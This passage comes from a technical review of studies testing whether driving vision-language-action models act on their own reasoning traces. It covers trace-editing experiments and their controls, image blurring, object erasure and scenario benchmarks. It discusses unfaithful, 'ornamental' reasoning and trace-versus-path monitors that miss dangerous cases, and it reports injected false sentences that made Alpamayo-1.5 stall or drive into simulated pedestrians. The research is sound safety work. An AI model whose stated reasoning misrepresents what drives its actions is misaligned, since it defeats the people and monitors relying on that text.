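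The researchers then replaced the rules with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the text and the raw waypoints. This raised the number of mismatches caught to 18, with 15 false alarms. When they also gave the model the car's position relative to the lane, it caught 21, with four false alarms. They adapted its instructions to the new information too, so the lane data may not account for all of the improvement.

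The mismatches matter for safety. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

### Steering and speed together

In ordinary driving, almost any reasoning trace agrees with almost any planned path, because both usually amount to continuing straight. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded a thousand unusual scenes in Germany, such as road closures, construction zones and bad weather. They score four actions per scene: steering and acceleration over the first three seconds of the planned path, and steering and acceleration over the last two.

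The labeling method converts the text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and picks the action with the closest reference embedding. This handles paraphrases well, but it always returns an action, so a sentence that mentions only speed could still get a steering label. That matters for Alpamayo's short traces, which rarely describe four separate actions.

| Model | Average match | All four actions match |
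|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 59% | 28.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 61% | 15.9% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 56% | 14.0% |

AutoVLA ended on the stated side more than 90% of the time in the endpoint test, but all four of its actions matched in fewer than 30% of scenes in this test. The results are compatible because this test also checks speed and timing, and requires all four to match at once.

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the stated or the executed maneuver was better when the two disagreed. They turned the stated actions into a path with a simple model of a car's motion and scored both paths against reference maneuvers. Excluding ties, AutoVLA's stated actions scored better 86 percent of the time, partly because its executed paths were poor, with an average error of 22 meters. For Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose average errors were 3.3 and 2.5 meters, the stated actions scored better only 46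 and 38 percent of the time. Making those two models follow their stated actions would therefore have made their driving slightly worse.

### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

A model's executed maneuver can match its stated one even if the statement didn't cause the maneuver. For example, AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, along with its camera images. If the text repeats the instruction and the path follows the instruction, the text and path will agree on direction even if the path doesn't depend on the text.

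ORION's results are probably an example of this. At 2 to 4 m/s, its action matched its text in 96.5 percent of samples where the text called for acceleration and 85.7 percent where it called for slowing down. But Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the text's meaning doesn't produce a matching change in ORION's speed, which fits their view that the images influence the text and the speed separately.

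The reverse can happen when the text is late. For example, a car traveling at 8 m/s might write "slow down" and brake to 2 m/s because of that text, then hold that speed for the next 10 meters while still writing "slow down" at every step. The rules that Nguyen and colleagues use would count all 10 of those one-meter segments as disagreement, even though the text caused the low speed.

Text can also have a large effect on the car's motion without producing the stated maneuver. If a car that would otherwise have stayed at 8 m/s slows to 3 m/s in response to "stop", the text has cut its speed by more than half, but the maneuver still counts as a failure because the car didn't stop.

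## Editing a driving model's reasoning to see whether the car responds

To find out whether a trace moves the car, an experimenter can replace the trace and leave everything else alone. The model first runs normally and produces a trace c and a path a. The experimenter then keeps the same scene x, substitutes a different trace c′, and has the model compute the path again:

a = g(x, c, ε)  a′ = g(x, c′, ε)

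Here g is the step that turns the scene and the trace into a path, and ε is the random noise that a decoder like Alpamayo's starts from. The noise has to stay the same because two runs with the same inputs but different noise can produce different paths.

The replacement reaches the planner differently in each model. In AutoVLA, the new words replace the old ones in the sequence before the movement tokens. In ORION, Nguyen and colleagues replace the three answers that come before the planning question. In Alpamayo, they run the backbone over the new words one token at a time, which fills the key-value cache as if the model had generated them itself.

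The cached values for a sentence about a pedestrian also draw on the images, so they may still carry information that the road is empty. This could make the edit less effective than if the decoder received only the words.

The method also works only if the planner uses the reasoning as input, which some planners don't. In nuVLA, a driving model described in *nuReasoning* (2026), the action decoder receives the backbone's internal states for the images and the prompt but not for the reasoning, so editing the reasoning can't change the planned path. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study because its planner doesn't depend on the reasoning, and ImpromptuVLA because it writes a fixed planning template. In all four models they tested, the reasoning could affect the driving, so their results may overstate how much it does in driving models generally.

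### What each control rules out

Editing the reasoning can change the car's path for reasons unrelated to what the new text means. For example, the software that replaces the text may have a bug, or the model may react to any change in wording.

To test the software, Nguyen and colleagues convert the model's original trace to words and reinsert it through the replacement procedure, which should change nothing. Alpamayo's cache and paths were identical. ORION's paths differed by less than 2 millimeters at three seconds, probably because of rounding on the graphics card.

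A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words, so it measures how sensitive the path is to wording alone. Manalu and colleagues subtract this sensitivity in every scene:

Δ(edit) = D(a_edit, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self)

D is the average or final displacement error (ADE or FDE) between two paths, and a_self is the path that follows from the unedited trace. The subtraction is necessary because distances are never negative. Even if every edit only made the path jitter at random, the average distance would be above zero and could look like a response to the edit's meaning.

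Filler edits replace the reasoning trace with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as periods and line breaks, while deletion removes the trace entirely. If either changes the planned path much more than editing the trace's meaning does, the presence of ordinary text matters more than its content. But a large change is hard to interpret, because a model that always wrote sentences in training may plan badly when given a row of periods.

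Shuffling the words of a reasoning trace keeps its vocabulary and length but destroys its sentences. If the shuffled trace has the same effect as the original, the meaning of the sentences can't be causing that effect.

### ORION slows down for a repeated word

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on two empty roads in the CARLA simulator. They took a trace that ORION had written just as it braked and inserted it at every step of other drives. On the urban road, this shortened the planned path by an average of 0.43 meters at three seconds. Inserting the same trace with its words shuffled shortened the path by 0.42 meters.

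That trace described a clear, smooth road with one car far ahead, and its conclusion was to maintain speed, so it gave no reason to brake even in its original order.

The researchers then changed parts of the trace separately. At many steps, only changes to the generic opening about the buildings and the weather affected the path; changes to the list of objects and the driving decision did not. The opening contained the word "depicts," so they replaced the entire trace with that word, repeated to the same length. This shortened the path by 0.82 meters, nearly twice the effect of the sensible text.

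| Text inserted into ORION | Change in planned distance at 3 s | Average speed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Trace from a braking step | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same trace, shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| "Depicts" 3 times | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "Depicts" 150 times | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
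| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Car ahead, maintain speed | +0.22 m | 8.13 m/s |

Warnings about a pedestrian or a red light made the car go faster, and so did repeating "depicts" three times. More repetitions generally slowed the car more, although 50 had less effect than 30 on the urban road.

The warnings were shorter than the braking trace, so the difference in length could have hidden a small response to their meaning. The pedestrian trace and the trace about a car ahead make a better comparison because they begin with the same description. One ends with a decision to stop and the other to maintain speed, yet their effects differed by only 3 centimeters on the urban road and 1 millimeter on the suburban one. These two traces also differ in length, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests ORION is unlikely to be using the decision it writes.

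### Alpamayo-1.5 brakes for invented obstacles

On the same two roads, Nguyen and colleagues gave the Alpamayo models single sentences in their usual style. One was "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." A second was the same sentence about a pedestrian, and a third called for acceleration because the road was clear. The table gives the average change in planned distance at two seconds:

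| Inserted sentence | Alpamayo-1.5, urban | Alpamayo-1.5, suburban | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, road clear | +0.083 m | +0.233 m | +0.051 m |
| Stop for pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m | −0.066 m |

In Alpamayo, unlike in ORION, every change is in the direction the sentence calls for. The three sentences are about equally long, so length can't explain the pattern. The word "stop" alone might explain it, because the researchers report no shuffled sentences for Alpamayo.

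These shifts are small for an order to stop. A car that brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² for two seconds ends up 4 meters behind where it would have been at constant speed (½ × 2 × 2²). Ending up 0.39 meters behind in the same time requires braking at only about 0.2 m/s².

The effect was much larger in closed loop, where Alpamayo-1.5 drove with the same false sentence inserted into its reasoning at every step. With the stationary-car sentence, Alpamayo-1.5 was 2.1 meters behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 meters behind after four seconds, and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds (95 percent confidence interval, 17.1 to 23.0 meters). With the pedestrian sentence, the final gap was 14.9 meters.

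A steady extra deceleration of 1.1 to 1.3 m/s², about six times what the single predictions imply, would produce roughly these gaps. The difference is probably due to feedback. Each new plan starts from a lower speed, and the motion history given to the model now comes from a car that is already slowing. The 20.1 meters would then include the model's response to its own braking as well as to the text.

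The acceleration sentence had no detectable closed-loop effect on the urban road. On the suburban road, where Alpamayo-1.5's own traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there, the sentence got a stalled car moving in every trial. In single predictions, the sentence also had a larger effect on the suburban road, where it lengthened the path nearly three times as much as on the urban road. This would be expected if it had replaced text that was holding the car back.

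Nguyen and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1's responses as three to five times weaker than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in their tables the braking effects are six to eight times smaller on the urban road, and the acceleration effect is 1.6 times smaller. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning (RL), but also note that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data. R1 drove too erratically on these roads for a closed-loop comparison.

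The paper also reports Cohen's d, which divides an average effect by its variability, but the values for R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 can't be compared. The researchers calculated R1's d from the average for each seed. Alpamayo-1.5's must come from individual steps, which vary far more, since otherwise its d would be many times larger. For the stationary-car sentence, d is −1.08 for R1 and −1.04 for Alpamayo-1.5, so a reader who compares them could easily miss R1's weakness.

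### Driving into a pedestrian

The researchers also tested the opposite error by putting an obstacle on the road and continuously inserting the sentence about accelerating on a clear road. Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for the obstacle every time when it wrote its own traces. With the inserted sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the center of the lane in three of four. The sentence had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car.

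Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle does not stand out visually. The results for the two pedestrian positions are weak evidence for this, since they differ by only one crash. The contrast between the pedestrian and car results is clearer, but those obstacles differ in more than visibility, and the model may have learned to respond to them differently. Varying the size or distance of one kind of obstacle would be a better test.

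CARLA's unfamiliar simulated images may also guide Alpamayo less reliably and give the text more influence. The researchers therefore treat the effect sizes they measured for Alpamayo as upper bounds, but they expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images.

### Five edits on recorded drives

Manalu and colleagues used real images. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated nuScenes recordings, and AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV data. Deletion and filler were two of their five edits. The other three changed the driving decision:

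- A "mistake" is a language model's rewrite of the decision. For example, a nudge left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge right around a truck on the left.
- A "negation" puts a fixed sentence in place of the decision. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed.
- A "swap" inserts a decision that the model wrote for another scene.

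A second language model classified each decision by speed and direction, so that the researchers could choose replacements that differed in at least one of them. The table gives the average displacement in meters, after they subtracted the response to a paraphrase:

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
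| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The last column is their yardstick. They blank the camera images, measure how far the path moves, and express each text effect as a share of that distance. For mistakes in Alpamayo-1.5, the calculation is

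0.639 m / 3.28 m ≈ 0.195

Rewriting the decision therefore moves the path 19.5 percent as far as blanking the cameras does. This is the largest effect of any change in meaning. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled.

AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to the presence or form of the text. In these two models, the effects of deletion and filler averaged about 16 percent of the camera effect, compared with about 3 percent for changes in meaning. This agrees with the simulator results for ORION. An altered decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, although a negation had a somewhat larger effect.

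Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the decision in its reasoning trace moved its path by about half a meter or more, while deleting the whole trace moved it only 5 millimeters more than paraphrasing it did. A planner would behave this way if it normally got the same plan from the images and the text. The images still supply the plan when the trace is deleted, so the text's influence shows only when the trace conflicts with the images. A test that only deleted the trace would miss that influence.

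Alpamayo-R1's response depended on the type of edit. Swaps and negations moved its path only about a sixth as far as they moved Alpamayo-1.5's, which is close to the ratio for braking in the simulator, but mistakes moved it three-quarters as far. Manalu and colleagues don't explain why R1 responds to one kind of altered decision and hardly at all to the others.

Their measure also ignores direction. If a trace changes from "nudge left" to "nudge right," the path gets the same score for moving half a meter left as for moving half a meter right. *doPlan* (2026) reports a related experiment on Alpamayo 2.0 that replaced the passenger's instruction while holding the reasoning and noise fixed. Raising the model's guidance weight from 1 to 4, which makes the instruction steer the path more strongly, widened the gap between the two paths from 0.219 to 0.679 meters. The paper cautions that a wider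 gap doesn't establish that the car goes where the passenger asked.

### Five rationales at one intersection

The *CausalDriveBench* researchers found no effect at all in Alpamayo-1.5. Their test used a single nuScenes scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five rationales that called for incompatible maneuvers:

- caution, because a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk
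- emergency braking, because the light has turned red
- aggressive acceleration
- a left turn
- a right turn

If the text controlled the path, the five plans should fan out. The researchers also hid the images, the motion history or both, to see whether the text mattered more when the model had less else to go on. They graded the results in words:

| What the model still received | OpenREAD: response to the rationales | Alpamayo-1.5: response to the rationales | Alpamayo-1.5: path with no reasoning |
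|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No deviation |
| Images only | No effect | No effect | Some deviation |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect | Large deviation |
| Neither | Good effect | No effect | Large deviation, hallucinates |

The last column compares the path with the recorded one when the researchers also hid the reasoning. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to follow the rationales once the researchers removed the images. Alpamayo-1.5 never followed them, even when the rationale was its only input, and the researchers call its reasoning "ornamental."

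Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo-1.5's path barely changes when the reasoning trace is missing. The findings conflict on the effect of false reasoning.

The *CausalDriveBench* experiment is weak evidence on that question. It covers only one scene and reports the results as plots and verbal grades, without distances. The appendix doesn't mention reinserting the model's own text, and no rationale changed Alpamayo's path under any condition. The experiment therefore can't show whether the decoder ignored the text or the software failed to deliver it. OpenREAD's response suggests that the method can work, but researchers have to write separate insertion code for each architecture.

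It's also unclear whether the researchers measured a path that Alpamayo-1.5 wrote as text or one from its action decoder, which produces its path on the road. The prompts they print for the model's other path predictions ask it to write waypoints as JSON, a text format for data. The appendix on masking refers to a "trajectory head," which suggests that they used the decoder there but doesn't confirm it.

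Another of their experiments suggests that text can move Alpamayo-1.5's path. In 1,000 cases, they put a hypothetical scene change in the prompt, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked for a new path. The path stayed essentially the same in 34 percent of cases and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8 percent. This experiment edited the prompt rather than the reasoning trace, and the prompts also asked a yes-or-no question, which may have changed the path by itself. Even so, the path changed in about two-thirds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument that such premises enter through the same inactive reasoning channel.

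### Why the three verdicts differ

All three studies ran Alpamayo-1.5, but they had little else in common:

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Simulated | Real, from NVIDIA's dataset | Real, from nuScenes |
| Scenes for text edits | Two empty roads | 349 driving events | One intersection |
| Edits | Speed | Speed, direction or both | Speed and direction |
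| Paths | Single predictions and closed loop | Single predictions | Single predictions |
| Measure | Forward distance gained or lost | Distance from the original path | Spread visible in plots |
| Verdict on the text | "Strongly causal" | "Weakly coupled" | "No effect" |

The first two verdicts are closer than they sound. The 20.1-meter gap accumulated over 5.9 seconds of driving, so the fair comparison is between single predictions. Nguyen and colleagues measured shifts at two seconds, while Manalu and colleagues averaged over the full path, which NVIDIA gives as 6.4 seconds for Alpamayo-1.5. If a shift comes from a steady change in acceleration, it grows with the square of time and its final value is three times its average. For mistakes, the final shift was 2.093 meters and the average was 0.639, a ratio of 3.3, so the assumption is reasonable. The shift at two seconds would then be about

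2.093 m × (2 / 6.4)² ≈ 0.20 m

The braking sentences in the simulator moved the path 0.33 to 0.39 meters. By this rough conversion, the "strong" effect is less than twice the "weak" one. The simulator's unfamiliar images or the difference in edits could explain the remaining gap.

Much of the disagreement in wording comes from measuring the effect of edits against the camera effect. The maximum score on this measure depends on the edit and isn't always 100 percent, so 19 percent may be less weak than it sounds. If the trace changes from nudging half a meter left to nudging half a meter right, a car that obeyed perfectly would end up at most 1 meter from its original path, or about 30 percent of the camera effect. If the trace changes from "keep speed" to "stop" at 15 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² would move the path by an average of about 14 meters, more than four times the camera effect. An average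 over both kinds of edit therefore can't show how well the car obeys either kind.

A better standard would be the distance from the original path to one that carries out the edited decision. By that standard, the simulator's single predictions also look weak, because they contain about a tenth of the braking needed for a comfortable stop.

Mixing speed and direction edits may also affect the results. Manalu and colleagues found that the side stated in Alpamayo's reasoning predicted the side on which its path ended no better than chance, although bends in the road confound that test. If Alpamayo-1.5 follows words about speed and mostly ignores words about direction, a study that mixes the two would find a smaller average effect. Nobody has reported separate results for speed and direction edits on this model. The mix can't explain the null result from *CausalDriveBench*, because its rationales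 included emergency braking.

Unfamiliar images can't easily explain the result either. The test did use frames half a second apart, while the original Alpamayo received four frames covering only 0.4 seconds. But the different cameras alone shouldn't have been a serious problem, because Alpamayo-1.5 accepts varying camera layouts, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*. NVIDIA also says the training data included unspecified public driving recordings, so nuScenes may not have been new to the model. And if unfamiliar images weaken the influence of vision, as Nguyen and colleagues suppose, the text should have had more effect in this test.

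Part of the null result may be due to changes too small to see in the plots. A shift of 0.39 meters at two seconds grows to about 0.9 meters at three seconds, when most paths in the benchmark end. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 30 meters in that time, so the shift would be only 3 percent of the path's length and could be hard to see. This would not explain why the rationales still had no effect after the researchers hid everything else. An insertion error or the use of written waypoints would explain it, but neither possibility has been tested.

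On balance, the experiments suggest that false reasoning moves Alpamayo-1.5's path modestly in a single prediction and substantially if it persists. Two groups found this using different edits and images, and both included controls that the third group lacked. Researchers could settle the question by running the same edits on the same real scenes, separating speed from direction, and recording which way the path moves. None of the three studies covers Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer 34-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA also trained with RL.

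### When the car follows bad reasoning

If a driving model acts on its reasoning text, errors in that text can affect how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. A hallucinated speed bump can stall Alpamayo-1.5, and a false statement that the road is clear can make it drive into a pedestrian, while ORION doesn't act on what such statements mean.

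The crash trials probably overstate the everyday danger. The researchers inserted the same false sentence at every step, whereas a brief error might disappear before it had much effect. The stalled car is better evidence of a practical problem, because Alpamayo-1.5 wrote those hallucinations itself and they persisted long enough to stop the car from finishing the route. The images were simulated, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen on real roads.

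ORION also shows that a model can be neither faithful nor robust. Its reasoning traces don't explain its speed, yet a repeated word can nearly halve that speed. Making a planner less sensitive to the meaning of the text doesn't make it robust if it still reacts to the text's length and form.

One response is to vary how much the text counts. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, give a driving model's reasoning a separate weight at each of the small steps in which the decoder builds a path. They adapt a technique called classifier-free guidance, which in its standard form combines two corrections:

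v = v(without text) + w · [v(with text) − v(without text)]

The weight w sets how much the reasoning text influences the model. At w = 0 the text has no influence, at w = 1 the model behaves as usual, and at w = 2 the text counts double. In one simulated scene, the reasoning called for a lane change that wasn't available on that road. The original model followed the reasoning and left the recorded path, which shows that driving models don't always ignore words about direction. A learned weighting reduced the text's influence and kept the car closer to the recorded path.

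In another scene, the reasoning was correct, but at full strength it made the plan run far ahead of the recorded drive. Checking traces for false statements would not have caught this. Reducing the text's influence on the planner makes the text less reliable as an explanation, because a passenger who reads "change lanes" can't tell whether the planner gave that sentence full weight or almost none.

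Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting hallucinations before they reach the decoder, or limiting the text's influence in safety-critical situations. A limit could allow the text to add braking but not to cancel braking prompted by the images. This would prevent crashes caused by text that wrongly describes the road as clear, but the car could still stop for an animal that isn't there.

Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares a trace with the car's path, but it would miss the most dangerous case, in which the trace wrongly says the way is clear and the car accelerates toward a pedestrian. The monitor would find no mismatch because the path agrees with the trace. The more closely a car follows its reasoning, the fewer errors this comparison can catch, and the more the car's safety depends on checking the trace against the scene.

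## Changing the scene to see whether reasoning and action change together

The editing experiments kept the scene fixed and changed the text. Researchers can also change what the cameras show, then let the model write a new trace and plan a new path. This can reveal that a trace has little to do with the road. It gives weaker evidence than text editing about whether the trace affects the path, because the new images reach the planner directly as well as through the new text.

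### Four possible outcomes

Mayumu and colleagues compare a run on the original images with a run on altered ones. They record whether the trace changed and whether the path moved by more than a threshold:

| Trace | Path | Their label | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | Text and path respond separately to the images, or both vary at random |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | The path shifts slightly and the old text still describes it |
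| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | The new text is a paraphrase, or gives another reason for the same maneuver |
| Same | Same | Robust | The change was irrelevant, or the model missed something important |

A model whose path doesn't depend on its text can still be labeled "faithful", because its text and path each respond to the images. The erased-tree test from Foutter and colleagues has the same weakness. The label also doesn't require the new text to match the new path. If erasing a pedestrian changed the text to "turn left" and made the car brake, the run would still count as faithful.

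A silent failure is serious if the car swerves while its trace still reads "keep lane," because anyone monitoring the text would miss the swerve. But "keep lane" describes many paths, so a faithful trace should stay the same when the car moves 20 centimeters within its lane.

A faithful model can also produce a reason-only shift. If a car is waiting for both a pedestrian and a red light, erasing the pedestrian should change the stated reason, but the car should still wait. Leaving both outputs unchanged is the right response to slight blur, but it is alarming when a pedestrian has been erased. The outcomes therefore mean little unless the experimenter knows how the model should respond to the change.

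### Blur and occlusion

Mayumu and colleagues blurred Alpamayo-R1's front camera images and covered 10 percent of their area with a rectangle, to imitate rain, fog or a damaged sensor. The reasoning text and the path both changed in 221 of 265 valid runs (83.4 percent). Only the path changed in 38 runs (14.3 percent), only the text changed in 5, and neither changed in 1.

The 83.4 percent is not good evidence of faithfulness. The text changed in 226 runs and the path in 259. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the expected number of runs with both would be

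265 × (226 / 265) × (259 / 265) ≈ 220.9

The observed number was 221, and the other three counts are also within 0.2 of what unrelated changes would produce. A model whose text had nothing to do with its driving would give a table like this. The table doesn't prove that the text and path were unrelated, though, because only six paths stayed the same, which is too few to reveal a connection.

So many paths "changed" that the threshold may have been very low, but the paper doesn't give its value. It does report that when the model planned twice from the same altered images, the average spread was 0.978 meters, so the two paths were typically 1.4 to 2 meters apart, depending on which variance formula the researchers used. A threshold below that distance would often count random variation as a response to the blur.

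The text also varies at random. Changing only the random seed changed the explanation in 88 of 100 clips. With three runs per clip, this means that at least one trace differed from the others, so either two or all three of the possible pairs differed. Two runs on identical images therefore produce different text between 59 and 88 percent of the time. With blur and occlusion, the text changed in 85.3 percent of runs, which is within that range.

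The missing control is a second run on the unaltered images. Researchers would run each clip many times with and without the blur, using different seeds, and measure how much more often the outputs differ between a blurred and an unblurred run than between two unblurred runs. They would also need a rule for which differences in wording count, since "stop for the lead vehicle" and "stop for the vehicle ahead" give the same reason.

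Using the same seed for both runs helps but isn't enough. A little blur can change one early word, which then changes the rest of the sentence. If the software draws random numbers for the text and the decoder from a single sequence, a longer or shorter trace also gives the decoder different starting noise. The path would then change with the trace's length, even if the decoder ignored its meaning.

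A model could even raise its "faithful" score by becoming more erratic. Mild blur usually gives a driver no reason to drive differently, so the best result in most of these runs would have been no change.

### Larger changes in the path

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a larger test of the same model, which applied eight kinds of image disturbance to each of 1,996 clips. The test measured how far each path moved, which is more informative than whether the movement crossed a threshold. On average, paths moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed identical (21.82 meters against 4.13).

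Those distances can't be averages per waypoint. Under the heaviest noise, the average error against the human driver rose only from its normal 2.00 meters to 2.30, which would be impossible if waypoints typically moved 10 or 20 meters. The figures may instead be the square root of the summed squared distances across all 64 waypoints, which would work out to about 2.7 and 0.5 meters per waypoint.

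The fivefold difference is evidence of a connection between text and path that the four-way count could not reveal. It doesn't establish whether the text influences the path or the path influences the text. Noise that hides the car ahead could change each separately, and in some scenes, such as at a yellow light, both are open to change.

A change in the text is still a useful warning sign, but less so as the images get worse. With light noise, paths deviated 12.8 times as much when the text changed as when it stayed the same. With the heaviest noise, the ratio was 2.7, because paths deviated considerably even without a text change.

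The heaviest noise changed the explanation in 52.7 percent of runs, compared with 85.3 percent under what Mayumu and colleagues call mild disturbances. The disturbances differ, so the comparison is rough, but it adds to the suspicion that much of the 85.3 percent figure comes from random sampling.

### Erasing the object named in the trace

Blur affects everything in view, so it's hard to know which sentence of the reasoning should change. Manalu and colleagues made a more specific change by erasing the object the model had given as its reason.

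They used recordings from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset and first extracted the key object from each trace, such as "the stopped truck." They kept only traces with a single physical object they could remove, which excluded those about a curve in the road, for example.

A detector that accepts written descriptions then located the object in the first frame that showed it. A segmentation model traced the object's outline, and a video model tracked it through the remaining frames. The researchers repeated this for every camera view that included the object, since a truck erased from the front view might still appear in a side view. They reviewed the outlines and corrected them by hand.

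To choose a tool for erasing objects, the researchers had five annotators rate sample outputs from three candidates on a five-point scale. The annotators judged realism from the edited frame alone, then compared it with the original to check whether the object and its visual effects were gone and the surroundings intact. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. It can also remove shadows and reflections, which matters because the model could detect an erased truck from its shadow. The researchers discarded scenes with leftover clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's taillights.

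This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models can name different objects in the same scene, so each has its own set.

The new traces consistently no longer mentioned the erased object. This is good evidence of grounding, because a model that wrote stock phrases or guessed its reasons from the car's motion would sometimes still have mentioned it. But the new path did not always match the new stated maneuver. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

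The researchers found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and don't report how often they occur, so they could be common or rare. Some may also be false mismatches caused by bends in the road. The researchers planned to compare how far removing objects moved the paths with the effect of blanking the cameras, but they report no distances for object removal.

### What the erased object leaves behind

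When an object is erased from the images, the model still receives the car's original motion history, which may reflect that object. If the car had already braked from 12 to 6 m/s for a pedestrian, the history still shows the braking after the pedestrian is erased. The model may keep the car slow for that reason, even though it now writes that the road is clear. That would be a real mismatch between text and action, but it would not mean that the planner did not use the images.

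The study also doesn't report a control in which the researchers erased an irrelevant object of about the same size. If erasing a parked car on the far side of the road changed the text and path just as often, the changes might be due to editing artifacts or chance. Manalu and colleagues did use the same seed for both versions of each scene, which reduces random variation but, as with blur, may not remove it.

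Even with those controls, erasing an object changes the images and the text together. Two more runs would separate their effects:

| Images | Trace | What a path different from the original would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The one written for the edited images | The text affects the path |
| Edited | The original one | The images affect the path directly |

The same researchers had already built software for inserting text into all three models, so these runs should be feasible. They would be a better test than inserting an invented sentence, because the model itself would have written the inserted trace for a nearly identical scene.

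Because the test starts from the named object, it also can't find causes the trace leaves out. In the earlier example, a car slows for a van's brake lights but cites a cyclist. Erasing the cyclist would change the trace, but the car would still slow. This would reveal a problem with the trace's explanation without identifying the brake lights as the real cause.

Masking regions of the image one at a time could show which ones influence the action. *Embodied Interpretability* does this with robots and scores each region by how much masking it changes the predicted action. Robots that relied more on irrelevant regions did worse in new environments. The method does not measure the accuracy of any text, but researchers could compare the most influential regions with the objects named in the reasoning trace.

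### Changes described in words

*CausalDriveBench* describes a change to the scene in the prompt, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, but keeps the images the same. About two-thirds of Alpamayo-1.5's paths changed in this test. The benchmark scores each new path against a reference showing how the car should have moved.

No recording shows what the driver would have done in the altered scene, so the researchers constructed reference paths from their causal scene graphs. They used yes-or-no questions whose answers implied a change in driving. One language model checked that the change would alter the car's behavior, and another worked out positions and speeds for the altered road users when simple rules could not. An AI agent then placed the car's waypoints half a second apart. A program rejected any waypoint that left the lane network, hit something or required too sharp a change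 in motion, then smoothed the path. A final check for collisions and for leaving the road removed 177 of 1,177 paths.

The remaining 1,000 references are plausible responses rather than the only correct ones. The limit on speed changes, 1.5 m/s per half second, caps braking at 3 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car going 10 m/s, a driver might reasonably brake at 6 m/s². Over three seconds, that stop would differ from the hardest braking the limit allows by an average of 4.4 meters, about the same as the 4.46-meter average error of the 13 models tested.

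The reference paths also differ in when they start. In 209 cases, the change happens now and the model predicts the next three seconds. In the other 791, the change happened in the past and the reference path starts 1.5 seconds ago. But the prompt printed for one of these cases sets the starting point at the car's current position and includes no instruction to start in the past. A model that followed it literally would start its path 1.5 seconds later than the reference. The researchers call these 791 cases a stress test and report them separately.

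The table gives the average error on the original scenes and on the 209 forward-looking cases. The percentages cover both kinds of case:

| Model | Original scene (m) | Described change (m) | Path essentially unchanged | Changed in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34.0% | 16.8% |
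| RecogDrive | 1.19 | 4.30 | 89.0% | 3.9% |
| ORION | 8.10 | 7.88 | 98.7% | 0% |

*CausalDriveBench* sorts failing models into those that freeze, those that swerve wildly and those that default to short, slow paths. It identifies swerving by how much a model's error grows once the prompt describes a change, but this doesn't work for accurate models. If a model predicts the original path well and then keeps predicting the same path, its error grows because the reference path has changed. RecogDrive's error more than tripled, which puts it partly in the swerving group, even though 89 percent of its paths hardly changed.

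Keeping the same action isn't clearly a fault either. The cameras still show an empty crosswalk, and a car should not brake for a pedestrian mentioned only in text. This test measures whether a model can plan for a hypothetical scene, which is a different skill from responding when the scene itself changes.

### Answers and paths across models

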